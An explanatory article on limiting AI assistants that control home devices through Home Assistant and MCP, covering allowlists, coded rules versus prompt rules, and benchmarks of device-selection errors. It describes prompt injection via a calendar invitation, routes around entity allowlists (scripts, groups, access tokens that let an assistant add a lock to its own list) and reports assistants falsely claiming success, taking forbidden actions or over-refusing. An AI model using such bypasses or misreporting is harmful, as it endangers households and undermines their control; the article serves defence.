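# Limiting what AI assistants can do through home automation: allowlists, state verification and fail-safe behaviour

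## How a request to an AI assistant becomes a physical action

An AI assistant for the home is a language model connected to software that lets it read and operate household devices such as lights, heaters, locks and garage doors. The model produces only text. When that text follows a set format, other software treats it as a command and passes it through a chain of programs, radio links and sometimes distant servers until a switch opens or a motor turns. People were controlling their homes by app and voice long before language models were involved, but a language model can also act on loose requests such as "it's too warm in here". This adds a new source of mistakes at the start of the chain.

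The devices usually connect to a hub, the software or box that lists them, passes commands to them and records their states. Home Assistant is an open-source hub that runs on a computer in the home. The nonprofit Open Home Foundation owns it, according to the December notes in Releasebot's *Home Assistant Release Notes* (2026). A household can speak to Home Assistant's own voice assistant, Assist, or connect an outside application such as ChatGPT or Claude.

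Matter is an open-source standard for controlling smart-home devices over Wi-Fi or Thread, a low-power radio network. *CSA Matter 1.6 Release*, by Montenegro, Son and colleagues, reports that the Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry body, launched it in October 2022. A Matter device can work with several controllers at once, so one lamp may take commands from Google Home, Apple Home and Home Assistant.

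The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). It lets one hub offer the same functions to many AI applications.

### Four devices and what they can do

A small household might have a lamp, an electric space heater on a smart plug, a front-door lock and a motorised garage door. The hub lists these as entities, each one a function that software can read or control. Home Assistant's *Glossary* gives the example of a smart plug on a coffee machine, which appears as two entities: a switch for the power and a sensor that measures it. Similarly, the heater's plug has one entity that switches the power on or off and another that shows how many watts the heater draws. An action is a named operation on an entity, such as turn off, lock or set temperature.

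The hub has no entity for the heater itself. Turning on the plug heats nothing if the heater's own knob is off, and may start a fire if someone has draped a towel over the heater.

| Device | Wrong action | Repeated action | Missing action | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | A dark staircase, or a bright bedroom at 3 a.m. | "Turn off" twice changes nothing; "toggle" twice puts the lamp back where it started | The lamp burns all night | Yes, short of a fall in the dark |
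| Heater on smart plug | Heat next to something that burns, or no heat in a freezing room | "Turn off" twice changes nothing; "toggle" twice restarts the heater | The heater runs on after everyone has left | The switch, yes; a fire or a burn, no |
| Front-door lock | Unlocking can let a stranger in; locking can shut a resident out | "Lock" twice changes nothing | The door stays unlocked overnight | The bolt, yes; a burglary, no |
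| Garage door | Opening exposes the house; closing can strike a person, a pet or a car | On an opener with a single-button control, a second press can stop or reverse the door | The door stands open | The door, yes; an injury, no |

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. "Turn off" is idempotent but "toggle" is not, which matters when a command may have been lost and the software has to decide whether to resend it.

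### From the sentence to the heater

A spoken request begins with a wake word, which the speaker listens for with a small detector. Small detectors make mistakes, and a television can produce a sound close enough to "Okay Nabu", one of Home Assistant's wake phrases, to start the assistant and light up the living room. The maintainers describe this fault in their notes on Releasebot, along with an optional preview feature that rechecks the audio with a larger detector. Speech recognition then turns the request into text. A typed request skips both steps.

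The text of a request may never reach a language model. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* explains that, by default, Assist first checks the text against its own fixed list of commands and forwards it to the model only if nothing matches. Assist would probably handle "Turn off the heater" itself but forward "could you do something about this heat?" to the model. Households can also write their own fixed sentences, which run before the model is tried. According to Home Assistant's *Ollama* page, these sentences do not run when the user is answering a follow-up question from the model, so the same words can trigger a fixed command at one time and go to the model at another. In an outside application such as Claude, the language model handles even the simplest command.

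The model receives the request together with a good deal of other text. There is the prompt, meaning the standing instructions from the developer and the household. There are the names of the entities that the household has exposed, that is, opened to the assistant in the hub's settings. And there is a list of tools, each one a function in ordinary software with a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments that the function accepts. In reply the model can write an answer for the user or a tool call, the structured request by which it asks for an action or a reading. Cut down to its essentials, and laid out as in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call for the heater might look like this:

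```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "HassTurnOff",
    "arguments": { "name": "Heater", "domain": "switch" }
  }
}
```

At this point the call is only a few lines of text and has not affected the heater. The model could as easily have written "Lamp" instead of "Heater". Tool names also don't always match everyday words. Home Assistant's standard prompt directs the model to use the turn-on tool to lock a door and the turn-off tool to unlock it, so a model that confuses the two could unlock a door it was asked to lock.

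Next, the hub's software checks the arguments. Home Assistant validates them against the tool's schema before the tool runs, and sends the model an error message if they fail. This catches a missing argument or a word where a number belongs, but not a well-formed request for the wrong device. Under the Model Context Protocol, client software should pass errors such as an out-of-range value back to the model so that it can adjust the arguments and try again. Retrying is useful when the model has misspelt a name, but undesirable when the hub has refused a request on purpose.

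If the call passes, the hub matches "Heater" to an entity and runs the turn-off action. Software specific to the plug's maker, which Home Assistant calls an integration, translates the action into the plug's protocol. Under local control, the hub sends the command directly over the home network, by Wi-Fi, Thread, Zigbee or Z-Wave, so it gets through even when the internet is down. Other products receive the command through the maker's servers. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page notes that Claude connects to the hub from the cloud even when the user is typing into the desktop application, so a request may need the internet both to reach the hub and, with these products, to reach the plug.

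Inside the plug, a relay opens and the current stops. The heating element stays hot for some minutes.

The plug then sends its new state to the hub, or the hub polls for it at regular intervals, and the hub records "off". This record is the reported state. Home Assistant's *State and state object* page describes two values for when the hub has no state to record, "unavailable" (for instance, when it cannot reach the device) and "unknown". Some devices cannot report anything. Infrared control is one-way, so Home Assistant (2026) records an assumed state for the LG televisions it operates by infrared.

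The tool's result goes to the model, which may call another tool or write "The heater is off." That sentence is based on the hub's reply, which may confirm only that the command was accepted, not that the heater stopped. Home Assistant's sample code for developers allows up to ten rounds of this exchange between model and tools per request, so one sentence from the user can trigger a series of actions.

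### Four kinds of failure

The model can choose the wrong action. If someone asks it to turn off a heater, it may pick the lamp or the heater in another room, or pick the right plug but send "on" instead of "off". Every later stage may then work perfectly and still carry out the mistake. Home Assistant warns that smaller models, the kind a household can run on its own computer, are more likely to make mistakes.

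A different kind of failure occurs when the model follows someone else's instruction. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers write in a March post (2026) that language models act on instructions in whatever text they read and cannot reliably tell the user's words from an attacker's. They cite a demonstration in which researchers hid instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event, for an assistant that could both read the calendar and run code on the user's computer. If the assistant could control a front-door lock instead of running code, a stranger's calendar invitation might contain a request to unlock the door. The television that wakes the speaker is a similar problem, but an accidental one.

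An action can also appear in the record without having happened. If a plug's relay contacts have stuck together, it can accept "turn off" and the hub will show "off" while the heater stays on. A garage door can start to close, then go back up because a bicycle is in the way. If the assistant relies only on the hub's record, it will tell the household that all is well, and they may drive away. Somebody would notice if this happened with the lamp, but perhaps nobody would notice a heater left on in a back room.

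Finally, the assistant can lose control of a device partway through a task. If it turns on a heater for an hour and the hub crashes after ten minutes, the command to turn the heater off never comes. If the connection drops just after the assistant sends a command to the garage door, no reply arrives, so the door may or may not be moving, and repeating the command could reverse it. The current version of MCP offers little help because it has no protocol-level session. A server that needs to relate one call to the next has to do so itself, by giving the model an identifier to send back.

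### Where a limit, a check or a fallback can sit

A limit stops an action before it reaches the device, a check compares the outcome with the request, and a fallback takes over when part of the chain is unavailable. Each can be placed at several points in the chain, and its placement determines how much it covers.

The second wake-word detector first checks whether anyone spoke to the assistant at all. Later, the hub can leave the lock out of the list of tools and entities it offers to the model. It can also refuse particular arguments, such as a temperature above a set value, or hold a call until a person approves it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call. It also prescribes no particular way of asking, so an application can implement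 MCP without ever asking anyone.

Devices can also enforce limits. Matter 1.6 introduced thermostat suggestions, which the Connectivity Standards Alliance describes in *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. A controller sends a time-bound proposal instead of a direct command, and the thermostat checks it against the user's preferences and current conditions. If somebody has just turned the dial, the thermostat can decline a suggestion that arrives moments later, and it returns a standardised explanation. This feature does not protect the heater on its smart plug, because the plug switches on when it receives an "on" command.

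A limit set in the AI application restricts only that application. A limit set in the hub applies to every assistant that goes through the hub, but if a Matter lock is also paired with a second controller, commands from that controller can still open it. Only a limit in the lock itself applies to commands from every route. However, the lock has very little information on which to base a decision, while the hub can use the time of day, who is at home and data from other devices.

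The system should check the result after an action, preferably with a measurement that doesn't depend on the part being checked. When a smart plug controls a heater, the plug's power meter is better evidence than the recorded position of its switch. If the relay sticks when the heater is switched off, the meter will still show a thousand watts or more. A fallback must also be independent of the part that might fail. For example, a one-hour timer that runs in the plug rather than the hub keeps counting if the hub stops.

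### Rules in code and instructions in a prompt

A household that wants the assistant never to unlock the front door could put that rule in the prompt. The model then reads the rule alongside the user's request, the tool descriptions and perhaps a calendar entry written by a stranger. The rule makes an unlock call less likely, possibly much less likely. But the model can still produce that call because it misread the situation or because other text influenced it more, and no later step blocks the call.

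A rule in the hub's code can also limit what the assistant does. Before running any tool call from the assistant, the hub checks the entity and the action against a list and refuses any call the list does not permit. This blocks forbidden calls even if the model has misinterpreted a request or an attacker has fully manipulated the model.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can label a tool as read-only, destructive or idempotent, and a client can use these labels to decide when to ask for confirmation. Home Assistant attaches the same labels to its own tools, with defaults that assume the least safe case. The MCP maintainers warn that the labels "aren't enforcement", since a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. They advise keeping safety guarantees in deterministic controls, meaning software that gives the same answer every time.

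In Home Assistant, an automation can give a model a single job, called an AI task, such as judging from a doorbell picture whether a courier is at the door. Home Assistant's *AI Task* page states that such a task uses no AI tools and so cannot control devices. A person holding up a sign reading "unlock the door" might mislead the model, but the model could only return a wrong answer. In the page's example, the automation plays a thank-you message if the estimated probability of a delivery driver is at least 90 per cent, so the worst result is a message played by mistake. If a household's automation unlocked the door based on the same answer, the model would in effect control the lock.

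How well a coded rule works depends on what its author foresaw. It has to cover every route to the device, because it is useless if the assistant can also reach the lock through a broader tool. It also cannot determine what a person meant. If "turn off the heater" could refer to either of two permitted heaters, an allowlist that includes both will let the assistant turn off the wrong one, so the choice depends on the model and the information about the rooms in its prompt.

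## How often assistants choose the wrong device or action

The more often a model chooses the wrong device or action, the more mistakes the limits outside the model have to catch. Researchers have measured how often this happens mainly in simulated homes. In these tests, the best models are right about nine times in ten when a request names one device and one action. They do worse when a request covers several devices or a schedule, and sometimes worse still when the right response is to do nothing.

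### One device or several

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 virtual homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions for them written by GPT-3.5. The model under test receives the state of every device, the commands each device accepts and one instruction. It must write the exact commands, or an error code for any part of the instruction that needs a missing device or function. The table gives an example of each of the five types of instruction, adapted to the small household, and the share of each type that two OpenAI models got completely right with four worked examples in the prompt.

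| Type of instruction | Example | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | "Turn off the lamp" | 83.8% | 74.3% |
| Invalid, one device | "Start the dishwasher" (there is none) | 88.4% | 87.1% |
| Valid, several devices | "Turn off the lamp and lock the front door" | 57.5% | 45.7% |
| Invalid, several devices | "Start the dishwasher and open the skylight" | 64.0% | 61.9% |
| Mixed, several devices | "Turn off the lamp, lock the front door and start the dishwasher" | 38.5% | 23.4% |

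Of the 13 models, o3-mini did best overall. It also had the highest score on mixed instructions, at 38.5 per cent. These instructions contain about six operations on average, and one wrong operation fails the whole instruction. Without the worked examples, o3-mini scored 0.2 per cent, so the scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their data, it beat GPT-4o in every category, but it still scored below 70 per cent on valid and mixed instructions for several devices.

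They also sorted GPT-4o's errors into three overlapping groups. In 43 per cent, the model overlooked something in the prompt. For example, when told to lower a volume of 28 by 3, it set the volume to 20. In 28 per cent, it rejected a valid instruction, such as refusing to set a bedroom light to half brightness because the light was off. Another group, 34 per cent, had formatting errors, such as unwanted quotation marks around a mode name. A real hub might reject a badly formatted command or might carry it out correctly, but either result is a different problem from unlocking a door by mistake.

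### Why a success rate and an F1 score differ

HomeBench also reports an F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct answers. Precision *P* is the number of correct operations divided by the number the model wrote. Recall *R* is the number of correct operations divided by the number the instruction required. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose someone leaving the house asks the assistant to turn off the lamp and the heater, lock the front door and close the garage. The assistant gets three of these right but opens the garage door instead of closing it. Precision and recall are both 3/4, so F1 is 75 per cent, while the success rate for this request is zero. If the assistant had forgotten the garage, precision would be 3/3 and F1 would rise to 86 per cent. The score would be the same if it had forgotten the lamp instead, because F1 does not measure how much each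 mistake matters.

On mixed instructions, o3-mini had an F1 of 85.6 per cent and a success rate of 38.5 per cent. A rough calculation shows how both can be true. Requests in the test set averaged 6.2 operations, and if each operation had an independent 85.6 per cent chance of being right, a request of that length would be entirely right about 38 per cent of the time (0.856^6.2 ≈ 0.38). The close match is partly luck, because real errors aren't independent and F1 isn't quite a per-operation accuracy.

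In an October 2026 rerun of HomeBench, *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on 250 randomly chosen mixed instructions and reported only F1. They tried each model with a plain prompt, with a prompt tuned by software on training examples, and in two kinds of loop. In a ReAct loop, the model alternates between reasoning, acting and reading the result. In a Reflexion loop, it also criticises its own earlier steps.

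| Model | Tuned prompt | Plain | Reflexion | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 88.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.6 | 86.7 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2 | 86.2 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.4 | 46.4 | 44.6 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.7 | 34.3 | 28.8 | 27.7 |

The proper comparison for the top score of 89.9 is 85.6, not HomeBench's 38.5 per cent. That gain of about four points is smaller than the rerun's margin of error, which is up to 6.2 points. By the same rough arithmetic as before, an F1 of 89.9 would leave about half of the requests with at least one mistake.

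DeepSeek-R1 appears in both papers. With a plain prompt it scored 79.0 in the rerun but only 23.2 in HomeBench, where four worked examples raised it to 77.7. The model was the same, so the gap must come from how each team set up the task. The loops made little difference or did harm, probably because the prompt already contained all the information and there was nothing to look up. (They looked more useful in the paper's small separate test of recovery from failures.)

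### Vague requests, schedules and bigger homes

People also say things like "it feels sticky in here" or ask for something to happen later. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator whose devices follow the Matter standard and change the temperature, humidity, light and air quality around them. An assistant must use tools to find out what is in a room before acting, and for most feasible requests the simulator then checks whether the home ended up in the right state. The researchers tested 18 models on 600 episodes covering six types of request, each in a feasible and an infeasible version.

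On explicit commands, Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 88 per cent of feasible episodes, GPT-5.1 in 86 and GPT-4.1 in 84. For vague complaints the figures were 52, 80 and 44 per cent respectively, although part of GPT-4.1's shortfall came from the simulator checking a light before it had finished changing. Scheduling was harder still, with GPT-5.1 succeeding in 60 per cent of requests tied to a time, 72 per cent of those tied to another device finishing, and 56 per cent of those requiring coordination of several machines. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so a score of 86 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 74 to 93 per cent.

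Seo and colleagues offer a convincing explanation for the errors in scheduled commands. In more than 40 per cent of the successful explicit commands they examined, the model first sent an invalid call, then corrected it after an error message. The scheduling tool returns no such message. It confirms that it has stored the plan without checking whether the commands will work at the scheduled time. If a user says "Turn the heater off in an hour", a mistake may go unnoticed until the heater fails to turn off.

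GPT-5.1 produced better results but took longer, averaging 79 seconds for a feasible explicit command, compared with 23 for GPT-4.1.

The broadest of these tests, *SMH-Bench* (2026), comes from the appliance maker Midea and four universities. It has 1,100 tasks and covers 13 models. To pass a control task, a model must make the requested changes and leave every other device alone. The figures below are success rates when the model could query and control the simulated home through tools.

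| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple action | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | 69.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0% | 91.3% | 84.7% | 72.0% |
| Scheduled or triggered automation | 64.0% | 68.7% | 49.3% | 21.3% |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% | 65.0% |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.0% |
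| Question about the home | 88.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% | 76.0% |
| Average | 85.2% | 84.1% | 79.6% | 56.5% |

Even the best models again do worst on automations. They also make more mistakes in larger homes, mostly on complicated requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on single actions fell from 96.0 per cent in the small homes, which had about half a dozen devices, to 93.3 per cent in the largest, which had 135. On tasks with several devices or conditions, its success rate fell from 95.2 to 74.0 per cent, and that of the open model DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 80.8 to 14.0 per cent. The larger homes also had more rooms and different tasks, so the number of devices may not explain the whole drop. Still, the results give a household some reason to show the assistant fewer devices.

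In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa team, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) trained four Qwen models on smart-home requests. The models got the device wrong more often than the operation, the setting or the setting's value. Operations such as "set" or "turn off" come from the same short list in every home, but the right device depends on the home and the request.

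They ran one model three times with identical weights and some randomness in its output. For 24 per cent of HomeBench's valid instructions involving several devices, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so a command that works in a single test may fail later.

### Requests the assistant should refuse or question

When someone asks for a device that doesn't exist, a model may write a command for it anyway or substitute a real device. In HomeBench, GPT-4o wrote a command for an air purifier in a storage room that had none. A hub would normally find no matching entity and do nothing. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 was asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that wasn't there, and it turned on the one in the living room. That command is valid, and an allowlist that includes the living-room heat pump would let it through.

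Models are fairly good at noticing a missing device when the request names it. In SimuHome, GPT-5.1 handled 92 per cent of these requests correctly and GPT-4.1 handled 88 per cent. They did much worse with vague complaints that no available device could remedy, for instance because the cooling was already at its maximum. GPT-5.1 scored 50 per cent on these, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 56 per cent. Models differed widely in spotting requests based on the wrong time, such as when a user wrongly assumes it is 6 p.m. and asks for a light to come on at 6:05. GPT-5.1 caught the error every time, and GPT-4.1 caught it in only 12 per cent of episodes. For impossible deadlines, such as a wash that couldn't finish before the guests arrived, no model scored above 50 per cent.

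A language model graded these infeasible episodes, and an assistant had to explain the problem properly to pass. Some assistants may therefore have failed because they explained the problem badly, not because they took a wrong action.

An assistant should respond to an ambiguous request with a question instead of a refusal. When *SMH-Bench* gave models a full description of the home and one chance to answer, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted in 32 tasks where it should have asked, and asked in 33 where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly acted in 46 tasks and wrongly asked in 14, while GPT-5.4 wrongly acted in 25 and wrongly asked in 60. Claude's success rate on ambiguous requests rose from 61.3 to 91.3 per cent once it could use tools to look things up and respond step by step.

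A high score for refusing impossible requests can be misleading, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks. Zhang and colleagues pruned models, removing parts to reduce the computing power they need, and then retrained them. Before pruning, Qwen3-4B refused 7.7 per cent of the HomeBench requests it should have carried out. One version with half of the model pruned away correctly withheld action on 99.9 per cent of impossible requests, but it also refused 80.8 per cent of the requests it should have carried out, which would make it almost useless as an assistant.

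Not every failure sets off the wrong device, so a failure rate of 15 per cent overstates how often that happens. In *SMH-Bench* with tools, 40 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's classified errors were calls that the simulated home rejected because they lacked a required argument. For GPT-5.4, 58 per cent of classified errors were cases where the expected change to a device was missing from the result. The outer limits have to deal with the remaining errors, which are well-formed commands that do the wrong thing, but the headline scores don't report these separately.

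### How far the tested models lag behind

HomeBench's best model is nearly two years old, and GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025. The strongest models in *SMH-Bench* are about a generation behind the leading commercial models of December 2026, which would probably score higher. For households that run a small model on their own computer, the older results are less out of date, and the Qwen3.5-4B column is probably a better guide than the Gemini one.

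A November 2026 test with newer models gives some reason for caution. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave six models control of household devices and a simulated robot, and set them 20 tasks, many of which began with an alarm that might be real or false. The best model, Astra, scored 61.9 per cent, but much of the difficulty lay in the robot's work, such as emptying a dryer, so this score can't be compared with the others. More relevant here, 42 of the 122 failed episodes included a forbidden action, while 16 lacked a required intervention. Astra shut off the stove or the water within about a second in all 14 of its episodes with smoke or leak alarms, although in eight of them the alarm was faulty or had a harmless cause.

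Good behaviour in one home didn't reliably carry over to others. Gemma 4 31B took no forbidden action in the main simulated house. When ElMallah and colleagues ran it in ten more homes, it took a forbidden action in 15 of 174 episodes, and it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where they tested that task.

### Reports about Gemini for Home

There is less evidence from real households. Google's update notes for Gemini for Home, the language-model replacement for its older voice assistant, describe several faults in choosing devices. Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Get Big Updates and Improvements* reproduces the notes of 2 March 2026. After that update, "turn off all lights" applied only to the user's current home, and "turn off the kitchen" only to lights. Devices not assigned to a room no longer responded to requests about a room.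 The assistant also began using the manufacturer's data to recognise a lamp called "Table Glow" as a light.

9to5Google adds that the kitchen command no longer switches plugs. The example household's heater is on a plug, so if "turn on the living room" worked the same way before the update, it could have started the heater along with the lamp.

Eight months later, Google was still working on the problem. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a November update lets Gemini ask which device the user means when several match, and should also reduce unhelpful refusals.

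These notes show that Google thought the faults worth fixing, but they don't include the numbers of commands and mistakes needed to calculate an error rate. The notes may also contain errors, since Google (2026) says that it produces them with Gemini's help and may need to correct them. The updates reach users gradually, so two households giving the same command on the same day could have got different results.

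## Restricting which devices the assistant can reach

A wrong command does less harm when the assistant can reach only a few devices. The hub's allowlist sets which entities an assistant may use. If it leaves out the front-door lock, the model can't send an unlock command directly to the lock.

### How an entity gets onto the list

In the Expose tab of Home Assistant's voice assistant settings, the owner selects an entity and ticks which of Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa may use it. According to Home Assistant's *Exposing entities to Assist*, this is meant to prevent people from accidentally controlling sensitive devices such as locks and garage doors by voice. Since each assistant has its own tick box, an owner can hide a lock from Assist but forget that Alexa can still use it. The tab also has a button that exposes many entities to all the assistants at once.

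Exposure applies to an entity, not a whole device. The owner of the heater's smart plug can expose the power meter but not the switch, so the assistant can read how many watts the heater draws but can't turn it on. The lock has a single entity that both reports whether the door is locked and accepts commands, so exposing it lets the assistant check, lock and unlock the door. An owner who wants the assistant only to check the lock has to create a separate sensor entity that copies the lock's state.

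All language models that use Assist share one list of exposed devices. Each request from a model includes an assistant name, which the hub uses to check whether a device is exposed. Home Assistant currently supports only one name here, "conversation", so with the built-in tools a household can't give Claude a shorter list than the kitchen speaker has.

### Which devices start on the list

Several users have found entities exposed to Assist by default, although Home Assistant's *Best practices with Assist* says nothing is exposed until the owner chooses it. The user who posted *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* in 2026 found more than 300 exposed. In another forum thread, *WTH Are all new entities exposed to Assist by default?*, a user described adding a 48-port network switch and finding 69 of its ports and interfaces exposed. The user worried that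 a misheard command might turn off an important port.

Home Assistant's own code explains much of the disagreement. Each assistant has a setting that determines whether the hub exposes new entities automatically. If it is off, the documentation is right and nothing appears on the list by itself. If it is on, the hub decides by type. The automated tests in a November 2024 copy of Home Assistant's code turn the setting on for Alexa and check the results:

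| Entity | Starts exposed when the setting is on? |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes |
| Media player | Yes |
| Door sensor | Yes |
| Temperature sensor | Yes |
| Sensor with no stated purpose | No |
| Lock | No |
| Built-in group of all locks | No, and the hub refuses if the owner tries to expose it |

The setting is off by default for Alexa. Users have reported that Assist exposes devices automatically since at least 2023, when one of them filed a feature request, titled *Assist*, for a way to stop it. The default may have changed since, or may not apply in every home. In October 2026, a journalist connected Claude through Assist for Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, and Claude found no devices until the journalist exposed three office lamps.

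The tests don't cover switches or garage doors. The network switch suggests that the hub exposes switches automatically. If so, the heater's plug would start on the list. The household should assume the garage door does too until the Expose tab shows otherwise.

Locks should be off the allowlist by default, but this isn't certain. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood expected Assist to pick up neither of two Z-Wave door locks, but found that it had picked up one. One possible explanation is that the hub stores its first decision about each entity. In the tests, a thermostat that the hub had checked while automatic exposure was off stayed unexposed after the setting was turned on. If the same holds in reverse, an entity exposed under an older rule would stay exposed, and turning the setting off would prevent new additions without removing existing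 ones.

A shorter list also helps the model. The 2026 user with the long list was running a 7-billion-parameter model on a home computer, and the descriptions of 397 entities filled the model's context window. The model output the list instead of answering. After the user cut the list to 94 entities, the model worked well.

### What the model sees and what the hub refuses

The hub puts a description of each exposed entity into the model's prompt. In February 2025, Home Assistant's code for outside applications allowed the prompt to include each entity's names, type, description and areas (the rooms or zones the owner has assigned it to), but not its current state. The model has to fetch states with a separate tool because they change too often to keep in the prompt, as a reply in the forum thread *LLM Static Context* explains.

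The front-door lock isn't exposed, so it appears in neither place. A model asked to unlock the door will usually reply that it can't find a lock, but it may still write a call for "front door". That call passes the schema check because "front door" is valid text. The hub then looks for entities that match the name, type or area in the call and discards any that aren't exposed to the assistant. Home Assistant places this exposure check in the module that handles commands, so it works even if the model doesn't follow its prompt. If no entities remain, the hub reports a failed match, sends the model a result marked as an error, and sends no command to the lock.

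The same filter applies to commands that name a room. "Turn everything off in the hall" reaches only the exposed entities in the hall. But if the hub adds new devices to the list automatically, the command can reach more devices each time somebody installs a smart plug there.

Refusing an assistant's command protects the device, but the user may not learn that the command failed. In a 2026 forum post, *Local LLM*, a user describes a model that kept calling a tool named HassCallService, which the hub did not recognise. Nothing happened, yet the voice assistant said it had done what the user asked. Someone who asks such an assistant to lock a front door it has no access to could go to bed believing the door is locked.

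Assist also leaves out administrative tasks, so a model that has only Assist can't install an integration, rewrite an automation or add the lock to the list of devices it can reach.

### Access for ChatGPT, Claude and other applications

When Home Assistant introduced its MCP server in 2025, it gave outside applications the same narrow interface. Home Assistant said then that the server provided access to Assist and that the owner controlled which entities it covered. This changed with the release of 7 October 2026, which lets an owner switch on the server with one click and, on new installations, offers applications every available set of tools.

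Entity permissions apply to only part of what the Home Assistant server now offers, although Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison* reassured readers that they would still apply. Home Assistant's documentation from late November describes one set of tools called Device control, which is limited to exposed entities, and another called Home Assistant, which can read all entities, logs and history and perform any action. An application that connects with the default settings gets both, so a model that can't find an unexposed lock with the first set may still unlock it with the second.

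The tools that an application receives depend on the web address that the owner gives it:

| Address | Tools offered | Read-only option | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main address, default settings | All sets, including any that integrations add later | Available, but off | Required |
| Device control address (ending in /api/mcp/assist) | Device control only | None | Not required |
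| Address of any other set | That set only | None | Required |

Owners who set up the server before October keep the tools they selected. Everyone else has to turn off the option that exposes all tools, or use the Device control address. The Clubic journalist ended up using this safer address partly by accident, after the first connection attempts failed.

The administrator requirement stops a child or a lodger from connecting an application to the main address, but once an administrator has signed in, the model can use every tool that address offers. A household that only wants its lamp and heater controlled can connect the assistant to the Device control address using an ordinary account created for it.

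The read-only option works only on the main address, so an owner who ticks it there but gives Claude the Device control address has not made Claude read-only. It also relies on the tools' own labels, so a tool wrongly labelled as read-only would stay available. Read-only access can still reveal a lot. With the full set of tools, the assistant could read months of door sensor history and work out when the house is usually empty.

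The broader tools are becoming more powerful. According to the December 2026 notes on Releasebot, an AI assistant can now add integrations and organise areas, devices and entities. If it moves the garage door into the living-room area, a script written to switch off that area might also close the garage door. An unofficial server, ha-mcp, allows an AI to do considerably more than the official ones, and SmartHomeScene warns that it is easy to confuse with them. An owner who follows instructions for the wrong server may never have used the entity list.

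### Ways around the list

The hub checks the entity named in the assistant's call but not everything that happens as a result, so an owner can accidentally give the assistant access to a device in several ways.

A script is a saved sequence of actions. When an owner exposes one to Assist, the hub turns it into a tool the model can call, as Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains. The script's actions run whether or not the devices they use are on the allowlist. A "Good morning" script that turns on the lamp and unlocks the front door therefore lets the assistant unlock the door. Scripts don't appear in the entity list the hub puts in the prompt, so an owner who inspects only that list will miss them.

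Scripts can have input fields, which the model fills in. A script that switches on any device named in a field could let the model control every switch in the house. A script with no fields that only locks the front door is a good way to offer that action without exposing the lock itself. How well a script limits the model depends largely on what the script does and who can edit it later.

Integrations can also add tools to Assist. Such a tool's code can access the whole hub, so the tool's author decides which devices it uses. This has mattered more since November 2026, when Home Assistant added a built-in marketplace of community integrations that the project does not audit or test.

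Groups cause a similar problem. If the owner combines the lamp and the heater's plug into a group called "Living room" and exposes the group, the assistant can turn on both, even if the plug is not on the list. The hub does not expose its built-in group of all locks, but it can't detect every group an owner might create. Areas are safer when the assistant targets them directly, because the hub filters their contents. A script that acts on an area has no such filter and reaches whatever is in the area when it runs. Since November, owners have been able to exclude particular items from the area a script targets.

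Automations are rules that run actions when something happens in the home. If an automation opens the garage door whenever a certain switch turns on, anyone who can operate the switch can open the garage. The link may also be a physical effect, such as heat. If an automation opens a skylight when the room reaches 28 degrees, an assistant that can use only the heater can open the skylight by leaving the heater on.

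Each assistant has its own list of exposed devices, so a lock hidden from Assist may still be exposed to Alexa. Or it may be linked to Google Home through the manufacturer's servers, where Home Assistant's settings have no effect. An assistant that can play speech through a speaker could also, in principle, give a spoken command to an Alexa device in the same room, and media players are exposed by default in the tests.

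Access tokens are perhaps the most serious gap. A token is a long string of characters that lets a program act as a particular user. The 2026 user who shortened the list to 94 entities used a program that held such a token and had commands to list every entity's exposure and change it immediately. An assistant with the same token could add the lock to its own list, or skip the list and operate the lock directly. The program reads the token from a setting on the computer where it runs, so a coding assistant on the same computer may be able to read the token without anyone providing it. Home Assistant now shows when each long-lived token was last used, which makes forgotten ones easier to find and delete.

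### Why the Oregon State researchers avoided Assist

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez considered Assist when they connected their agent to a working hub at Oregon State University, but rejected it as too limited. Assist works only through set commands on exposed entities and excludes all administrative tasks. They wanted an agent that could help maintain a home as well as operate it, for example by writing automations.

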